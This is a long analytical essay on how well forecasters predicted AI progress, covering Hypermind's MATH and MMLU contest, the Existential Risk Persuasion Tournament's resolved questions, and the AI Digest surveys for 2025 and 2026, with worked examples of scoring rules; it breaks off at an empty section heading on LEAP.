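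Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, published his forecasts in *My Hypermind Arising Intelligence Forecasts and Reflections* (2021). He expected slower progress than the crowd did on both MATH and MMLU, so his forecasts were further from the results than the crowd's. Steinhardt had not recorded a numerical forecast, but in 2021 he wrote that he wasn't sure his range for MATH in 2025 would have reached 50%. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse, but his evidence was anecdotal. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

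### The second year

Hypermind's forecasters could revise their forecasts for 2023 until 14 August 2022, about six weeks after Minerva's release. By then Metaculus had asked its users the same questions, in *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Steinhardt also recorded forecasts this time, after an hour's discussion with his research group. The table shows the medians in mid-July 2022.

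| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | about 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results came from OpenAI's GPT-4, which researchers had trained further for the MATH result. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged Metaculus slightly better than himself and put Hypermind last. He also ranked Hypermind behind the specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments) in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

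Hypermind ranked low because of MMLU, where the result was far outside its forecast distribution. On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better than Metaculus, because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. The MMLU error is hard to excuse because Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt did, and his public post had already called their median too low. He had pointed out that combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would give about 74%, without further advances. However, one contestant raised the possibility, in a comment on the review, that the aggregate may have included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated.

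Steinhardt's forecasts were not fully independent of Metaculus' either. His own analysis of MATH gave a median of 71%, which would have been more accurate, but he raised it to 73% to bring it closer to the Metaculus crowd. The record had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month since March 2021, and at that pace it would have reached 85% in another year. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He also got 71% by listing the improvements that researchers could still make, such as better ways of choosing among a model's answers.

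He later checked this reasoning against what had happened. By his rough estimate, using a larger and better-trained model added 11 points, training it on its own worked solutions added another 8, and having less specialised mathematical training than Minerva slightly reduced the gain. He had expected most of these improvements but had forgotten that newer models also train on more data. Checking the reasoning is useful when there are only two results, because a forecaster can get both roughly right by luck.

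The rules also affected which forecasts looked accurate. The OpenAI paper behind the MATH result included a better method of choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded that method because its training used data the rules did not allow. Including it would have raised the record to about 80%, so his median of 73% would have been too low instead of too high, and Hypermind's error would have grown from about 5 points to about 15.

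The Metaculus crowd does worse under Metaculus' own scoring than in Steinhardt's ranking. For the 2023 MATH date, Metaculus lists a median of 76.3% and a middle half from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result fell just below that range. The crowd's Baseline score was 7.1, only slightly better than a uniform guess. Steinhardt had judged the July 2022 forecast, and the crowd apparently moved away from the answer afterwards.

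### The answers for 2024 and 2025

In his 2023 review, Steinhardt looked forward to another round of results a year later, but that review seems to have been his last public one of the contest. Hypermind may have scored and paid the later rounds without publishing an analysis. The 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, so the public record for the two vision benchmarks effectively ends after one year.

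Metaculus' copy of the MATH question has a similar gap. In March 2025, Metaculus listed 69.6% as the answer for 2023 but gave no number for 2024. Forecasting closed in June 2025 and the answer was due that August, but in October Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved. The most distant forecasts, which these contests exist to collect, have therefore received the least scrutiny.

Other results are enough to judge the 2021 MATH forecasts roughly. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked Metaculus users a separate question about the record by the start of 2025, and it resolved at 94.8%. Records never fall, so if the contest's judge had accepted the same results, the answers for the last two dates would have had to fall in these ranges:

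| Date | Forecast from 2021 | Record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | between 69.6% and 94.8% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The crowd's range for 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%, and every answer in the range shown is far above that. The four failures are not independent, because Minerva's lead over the forecast carried over to the later dates. The 2022 revision cut the error for 2025 from more than 40 points to about 7. In July 2022 the Metaculus median for June 2025 was 88%, and the record turned out to be 94.8%. By March 2025 the median had risen to 97.2%, but by then scores had so little room left to rise that forecasting them took little foresight.

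The last two dates are harder to resolve exactly. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Commenters on Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether this counted. One, who had helped collect the human scores, argued that a calculator lets a system find answers by trying a thousand possibilities, and that a clarification on Barnett's question had excluded such tools. Another replied that the wording of the later Metaculus question did not exclude them. By 2025 developers were also reporting scores on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, and the contest's quoted rules don't cover subsets. Either issue could have delayed a resolution, but Metaculus' page gives no reason for the delay.

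### Why the forecasts were too low

One explanation is that forecasters in 2021 had seen only weak early attempts at MATH. Researchers had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, but not with step-by-step prompting, which gets a model to write out its working before it answers, or with voting, which takes many answers from the model and chooses the most common one. Minerva used both techniques. Voting added almost 17 points, so Minerva would have scored about 33% without it. Because that is still above the crowd's forecast for 2024, voting cannot explain the whole surprise.

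A low score is weak evidence that a problem is hard when few people have tried it. One commenter cited LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He suggested that even 80% on MATH should have had more than a 5% chance, though he conceded he was judging with hindsight. Prieto's results showed that scores on other benchmarks have barely risen for years, so these precedents support forecasting a wide range of scores more than forecasting a high score.

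This explanation fits MMLU less well, because the gains came mainly from larger and better-trained models, and GPT-4 set the 2023 record without any new prompting technique. Hypermind's forecasters also made their second large error on MMLU after Minerva's published results had shown how much step-by-step working could help.

Another explanation is Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a forecaster could make a distribution. Lifland complained at the time that the limits seemed arbitrary, varied between questions and made his forecasts and the crowd's much too narrow. He later gave a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the 2022 MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps the crowd's as well. On MATH, however, he had not reached the limit. He would have liked to add a longer upper tail, but he was 90% sure that the 50.3% result would still have exceeded his 95th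 percentile.

Steinhardt had a better test of this explanation. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong track record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score for 2026 using software that accepted any distribution. The team gave about a 25% chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score four years early. Without a limit, the forecast was wide enough to include the result, but its centre was still too low.

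The same test makes it unlikely that the contestants simply lacked skill or motivation. Samotsvety's forecasters earned a high hourly rate. Lifland (2022) reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that the team placed first in its first two seasons on the forecasting site INFER, and that he led the site's overall individual ranking. He still made a large error on MATH. The interface may also have hurt less-informed contestants, because it apparently displayed the current record beside the forecast, which one contestant thought had pulled their estimates down.

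Steinhardt also saw a pattern across the four benchmarks, in which capabilities had advanced faster than forecasters expected while robustness, which matters for safety, had advanced more slowly. A plausible reason is that training a better general language model usually raises the MMLU record as a side effect, while resistance to altered images may need dedicated work. But the evidence for slow progress on robustness is one result on one date, less than 4 points below the forecast and inside the 90% interval. The two large surprises were both on language benchmarks, and the video result was close to its forecast, so the results fit unexpectedly fast progress in language models at least as well as they fit a division between capabilities and safety.

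### What a width limit costs

The effect of a width limit depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster's real belief about the MMLU score is a normal distribution with its centre at 57.1 and a standard deviation of 8 points, but the interface allows no more than 4. (These widths are invented.) For a normal forecast with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log score of a result $y$ is

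$$\ln f(y) = -\ln\!\big(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\big) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Halving $\sigma$ makes the first term better by 0.69, but it multiplies the penalty for distance by four.

| Result | Log score, honest width of 8 | Log score, forced width of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 57.1, exactly at the centre | −3.00 | −2.31 |
| 67.5, the actual MMLU result | −3.84 | −5.69 |
| 94.7, a miss as large as the one on MATH | −14.04 | −46.49 |

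If her belief is right, the limit improves her score about half the time, when the result falls within 5.4 points of the centre, but lowers it by 0.81 per question on average. With the actual MMLU result, the limit lowers her score by about 1.8. A miss as large as the one on MATH lowers it by about 32, and she would need 47 results exactly at the centre to make that up, so one such question can decide a contest.

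Other scoring methods penalize the forced width much less. Under the CRPS, the same large miss scores 33.1 points with the honest width and 35.3 with the forced one, only 7% more. The uniform layer that Metaculus adds to each forecast also limits the penalty. If that layer held 1% of the probability, spread evenly from 0 to 100, both forecasts would have a log score of about −9.2 on the large miss.

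A width limit can also distort the centre of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that MATH will end near 12% and a 10% chance that a breakthrough will take it to 50%. If the interface accepts only narrow normal curves, she maximises her expected log score by centring the curve on her mean, 15.8%, although she thinks that result very unlikely. Lifland had this problem on one of the compute questions, where he wanted a lower centre and a longer upper tail but could not enter both. Anyone who later reads 15.8% as her median will conclude that she expected steady progress, when she expected either almost no progress or a large jump.

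## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, scored after three years

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The main questions were about the chance that AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other dangers would kill much of humanity by 2030, 2050 or 2100. FRI also included questions whose answers would be known within two or three years, several of them on AI benchmarks. By mid-2025 it had answers to 38 of the 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises the scores.

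### Design

The experts included 32 AI specialists, 12 people who worked on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate and 15 on threats to humanity in general. The participants debated 59 questions. Many of these covered several dates, such as the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and FRI presumably reached its total of 172 by counting each date separately.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate worked. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, where they discussed the questions and revised their answers. Next it merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, and then everyone forecast individually again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

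The debate did not bring the AI experts closer to agreement on when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of their estimates rose by 35% between the start and end of the tournament, while that of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 38%. The two groups also ended far apart. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the effort was spread too thinly. The organisers had asked him to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged him to look at more, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements.

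Paying people for accuracy was difficult. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments work badly for questions about existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. FRI could score the near-term questions against what happened. For questions about years after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

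### The AI forecasts

Three of the resolved AI questions were about the best score on a benchmark. Two used MATH and MMLU, which were also in Hypermind's contest, and the third used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes. "Experts" are those who specialised in AI.

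| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Nobody entered these percentages directly. On a numeric question a forecaster gives percentiles, such as the score she thinks has an even chance of being too low and the score she thinks has only a 5% chance of being too low. A curve through these points is her distribution $F$. The chance of any exact score is practically zero, so the natural figure to report is the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one, $y$:

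$$P(\text{score} \ge y) = 1 - F(y)$$

For the Olympiad, forecasters predicted a year, so the equivalent is the chance they gave to a gold medal by 2025, $F(2025)$. In both cases, a low number means progress was faster than the forecaster expected.

Read this way, all four results were above both groups' medians, but most of the misses were moderate. Only the Olympiad result fell outside the superforecasters' central 90% range, and none fell outside the experts'. The QuALITY result was close to the experts' median. Hypermind's crowd had done much worse on MATH and MMLU in 2022, though the XPT forecasters had the advantage of seeing that failure first.

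The MATH figure depends on which result FRI counted. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, and *AI forecasting two years in* gives the AI experts' median for 2024 as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%. A straight line between those points gives a 21.4% chance of a score above 89.5%, so FRI probably used a result close to that. Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025, and the same line gives a chance of less than 6% for a score above that. An earlier cut-off in 2024 or stricter rules about eligible systems could explain the difference between the two results. These estimates are rough, since a straight line through a group's percentiles is not any person's forecast, but they show how much a few points near the top of a benchmark can change how a forecast is scored.

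The superforecasters had started much lower, with a first-stage 95th percentile of 55% for MATH in 2024, barely above Minerva's recent 50.3%. The experts did not make this mistake, perhaps only because they had heard in time about Minerva's result, which Google published close to the first deadline. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, partly because at least one participant had cited Hypermind's failure as a warning against underestimating progress, but the forecasts were still too low.

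In August 2023, Steinhardt used Metaculus' newer forecasts in place of the results, which were not yet known. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. He concluded that the experts looked better, which proved right. However, FRI's probabilities imply that neither result exceeded either group's 95th percentile.

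The superforecasters also underestimated the cost of training an AI model by 2024, with a median forecast of $35 million. In a 2023 review of the tournament's original results on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cited a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

### Why the groups tied overall

FRI found that the experts' lead disappears across all 38 questions, with superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a normal distribution. The difference was not statistically significant.

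Climate technology accounts for part of this. Both groups expected it to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The expert score combines AI specialists' forecasts on AI with climate specialists' forecasts on climate, so an overall tie doesn't settle whether AI specialists are better at forecasting AI.

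The number of questions matters too. Suppose the four AI questions had been yes/no questions with the probabilities in the first table. The experts' Brier scores would have been better by 0.24 on average, which is a large lead. Spread over 38 questions, it shrinks to 0.025, and the superforecasters could cancel it by being better by just 0.028 on each of the other 34. (FRI scored numeric questions differently, so this only illustrates the dilution.)

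On many other questions, neither group had much chance to outperform the other. Alexander noted in his Astral Codex Ten review that the groups made similar forecasts wherever there was a clear historical record, as with global warming or declarations of health emergencies. They disagreed most about things that had never happened.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat simple forecasts that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly along an existing trend. This is a poor reason to forecast no change for AI. In October 2022, a no-change forecast would have put the 2024 MATH record at 50.3%, well below what either group expected.

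Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual participants by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median cancels errors that differ from person to person but not errors that nearly everyone shares, and both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI questions.

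FRI also gave questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The tie between superforecasters and experts therefore doesn't mean that the questions were impossible or that everyone was guessing.

### Short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk

The near-term questions were originally meant to help settle a much larger disagreement. According to Hadshar's account of the AI risk forecasts, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%. If the people with the best short-run scores had mostly been on one side, that would have been a reason to trust that side more.

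FRI divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The scores therefore do not justify giving extra weight to the superforecasters' low estimates, and the experts' better forecasts on MATH do not make their extinction estimates more credible.

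Short-run skill may still be related to long-run judgement, because a score from 38 questions contains a lot of luck, and luck pulls a measured correlation towards zero. If lasting skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is on the edge of statistical significance even with all 169 participants. The score also mixes subjects, and someone's error on the price of hydrogen is weak evidence about their judgement of AI. A score for the AI questions alone would be based on very few outcomes.

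Reciprocal scoring had earlier seemed to favour the low estimates. Hadshar reports that, within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters outperformed experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed many forecasts together, so they may have known one another's habits.

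Correcting the superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress would not remove their disagreement with the AI experts about risk. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, had arrived by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, whose median was still six times the superforecasters'. FRI also asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most had not changed their minds. Most of the dispute seems to be about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark results provide little evidence about that.

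### How much the result counts against superforecasters

Hadshar warned in 2023 that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extended to technical subjects or distant dates. They had earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The AI results fit that warning. McCluskey recalled that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. They also pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had raised economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted.

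But the same suspicion of hype would have helped on climate technology, where the superforecasters were less wrong than the specialists. Expecting new technologies to disappoint can be a good general rule and still fail badly on one of them. The superforecasters are generalists, but they matched experts in the experts' own fields over the whole set of questions. Their four worst misses were on related AI questions, so one mistaken belief about the pace of progress could have caused them all.

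The comparison group also has weaknesses. McCluskey, who saw only a small fraction of the participants, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Only nine AI specialists forecast the date of advanced AI, and only five forecast whether AGI would arrive by given years. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, the experts' lead depends on a handful of people.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* offers a more recent defence of superforecasters, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells their services. ForecastBench tests how well people and AI systems forecast real events, and superforecasters still led it in 2026. Their lead supports the claim that they are skilled forecasters in general, but Good Judgment acknowledges that most of the resolved questions had the shortest horizons. Their lead therefore does little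 to answer the criticism that superforecasters underestimate AI progress over two or three years.

Someone using the tournament to forecast AI benchmarks should give the AI specialists more weight than the superforecasters, and expect somewhat faster progress than even the specialists do. There is much less evidence for applying this outside benchmarks and mathematics.

### Questions due in 2030

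The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. FRI can then compare the same people's accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight, and check again whether accurate forecasters view long-run risk differently from the others.

One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1%, the AI experts' was 9%, and the median across experts of all kinds was 3%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the AI experts' 0.83. If he does not, the scores will be nearly equal, at 0.0001 and 0.008. Using one person's judgement makes the question easy to resolve, but participants had to forecast his standards as well as the technology.

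In a related question, forecasters predicted when the first publicly known AI system would meet four conditions. It must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 (90% range 2035 to 2120), and the AI experts' was 2046 (2029 to 2100). If a system met all four conditions in 2030, the date would be earlier than the superforecasters' range and just inside the experts'. If no system has met them by the end of 2030, most of both distributions will still be untested.

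The 2030 questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are less promising. The groups' forecasts for that year differed little or not at all, according to FRI's original report as quoted by Astral Codex Ten. MATH scores also have so little room left to rise that the 2030 result can hardly distinguish forecasters who expected slow progress from those who expected fast progress. On benchmarks, the groups disagreed most clearly about how soon scores would rise, which the 2024 questions have already tested.

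Other questions measure economic effects, including American spending on computer research and development, the share of working-age people in the labour force in rich countries, and the share of US economic output from software and information services. The answers could show whether forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores also underestimated AI's effect on the economy. The climate questions again cover the price of hydrogen and the amount of CO₂ captured from the air. The experts may have been right about the direction but too early, and the 2024 answers cannot rule this out. On health emergencies, both groups expected about two international declarations with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the answer will not show which group was more accurate.

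We will learn the least from the questions about AI catastrophe if no catastrophe occurs. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.35%. If this doesn't happen, the two groups' Brier scores will differ by about 0.00001, even though the experts' estimate was 35 times as high.

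## The AI Digest surveys and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasters in the earlier contests mostly expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Two newer projects can show how accurately people who expect fast progress forecast a single year, and whether specialists revise their views as results come in. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs yearly surveys with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. FRI runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which since June 2025 has asked specialists, superforecasters and the public for forecasts ranging from a few months to several decades ahead.

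### The 2025 survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later analysed the answers with the organisers. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

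Five questions covered benchmarks with some bearing on whether AI can do AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python software, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath has several hundred problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.

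Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll. The last column of the table shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
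|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On every benchmark, the median forecast had less than half the error of a forecast of no change. It was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but too high on SWE-bench Verified, and forecasts that were too high were rare in the earlier contests. A year is a short horizon, though, and Hypermind's crowd also came within about 5 points on MATH at roughly that range.

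Some of the results are less certain than the decimals suggest. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better if someone had tested them. It also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median's error from about 6 points to about 13. (OSWorld's maintainers changed many of its tasks during the year as well.)

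The intervals contained the result 77% of the time on average across the seven questions. This is only weak evidence of good calibration, because all the intervals on one question depend on the same outcome. If 100 people give nearly identical intervals, almost all of them will contain the result or almost none will, so the 906 intervals provide little more evidence about calibration than seven results would. They also came from only about a third of the people who answered each question, because giving an interval was optional.

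### How the o3 announcement moved the forecasts

In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) compared forecasts made before and after the announcement and found that the later ones were generally higher.

Epoch AI says the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. It presumably means percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median. If so, the medians were roughly 11% before the announcement and 51% after it, and neither was especially close to the final 40.7%. The overall median of 40% was so accurate partly because of how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement.

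People who answered later also started from a generous figure. OpenAI had tested o3 itself, but the survey used Epoch AI's own tests to decide the answer, and o3 scored at most 18.7% on those. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's reported 71.7% was the best of five attempts. The survey counted only single attempts, because an engineer fixing a real fault normally can't check a solution against the hidden tests. The best eligible score in December was 62%, but some respondents started from about 72% and argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of their curve. This may account for part of the overestimate. Other respondents started from 55%, because the organisers didn't update the reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened.

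Answering after the o3 announcement seems to have helped forecasters' rankings. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives three staff members' ranks among all 413 forecasters on the leaderboard and among those who answered in the same period, before or after o3. These ranks imply that only eight of the top 41 answered before the announcement, although early respondents made up a third of those on the leaderboard. Comparing people within each group would therefore be a fairer way to find good forecasters.

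### Outdated starting values

The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read respondents' explanations and found that some had stressed how hard the tasks were without extrapolating the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

The starting value was also wrong. The survey gave the record as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues did not know at the time that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

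The revenue forecast had a similar problem. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and with hindsight the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the correct starting value gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of almost 4.8.

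Respondents might instead have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower when revenue is growing. Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey and had earlier forecast in Hypermind's contest, doubted that this explained much. The survey's figures were annualised, so anyone who multiplied them by an expected growth factor would have reached the same answer under either reading. The written explanations don't settle the question, because 22 of the 33 didn't make clear which measure they used. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue.

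The same group overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three. Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a round number such as 1% or 2%. A few respondents predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses or worries about AI safety to attract much more attention.

### The annulled question

Four questions used the ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating in each area by the end of 2025. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (a model's ability to act and adapt without human control), 40% for persuasion, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI raised the cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings early that year.

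In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework and stopped rating persuasion, so the organisers annulled that question. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul the CBRN question too, because the new framework tracks those risks differently. The organisers eventually resolved the CBRN question as Yes. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old framework's condition of meaningfully helping people with only basic training in a relevant field.

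With the CBRN question included, the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If the organisers had annulled it, the average would have been 0.14. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the example shows how much one resolution decision can change the score in a small survey. Lifland, who was responsible for the resolution decisions and the scoring method, kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard.

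### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. But the two groups' average forecasting scores across the five benchmarks were almost the same, at −0.014 for the 2030-or-earlier group and +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard running from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

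The scores were similar partly because the median forecast was too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so expecting faster progress helped on the first and hurt on the second. The AI Futures Project's staff, who generally expect rapid progress, did particularly well on Cybench. Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th overall, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and two colleagues did worst on RE-Bench, because they had forecast too much progress.

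Timelines also depend on how people interpret benchmark scores. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that systems that replace workers will follow slowly.

This makes it hard to use the survey as evidence for any particular date. The AI Futures Project suggested that because forecasters with a median date of 2030 were about right on benchmarks, AI is "naively" on track to reach human level in 2030. But respondents who expected later dates did at least as well on the same questions, so the same reasoning supports their dates equally.

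### The 2026 survey

The organisers ran the survey again in January 2026, with questions on topics including benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. One question was about the time horizon, a measure from METR, the research group that created RE-Bench. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Respondents forecast how quickly the record time horizon would be doubling, based on the models METR had measured by the end of 2026.

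Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* puts the same question to traders on a play-money prediction market. At one point, prices implied a 53% chance that the doubling time would be under four months and a 5% chance that it would be over seven. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Lifland to 4.5 and Kokotajlo to 4. Traders can read published estimates before they bet, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the market were independent of the forecasters.

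Small differences in doubling time can substantially change a one-year forecast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published separate predictions for 2026. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the longest measured 50% horizon was then about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. Doubling every four months would give 40 hours.

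By early March she thought the forecast was clearly too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she also reviewed ten qualitative predictions five months before they were due. She had come to believe that her prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal had already failed, but on closer inspection the case was more ambiguous. Qualitative forecasts can be harder to score than numerical ones because people may first have to argue about what the words meant.

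### How LEAP works

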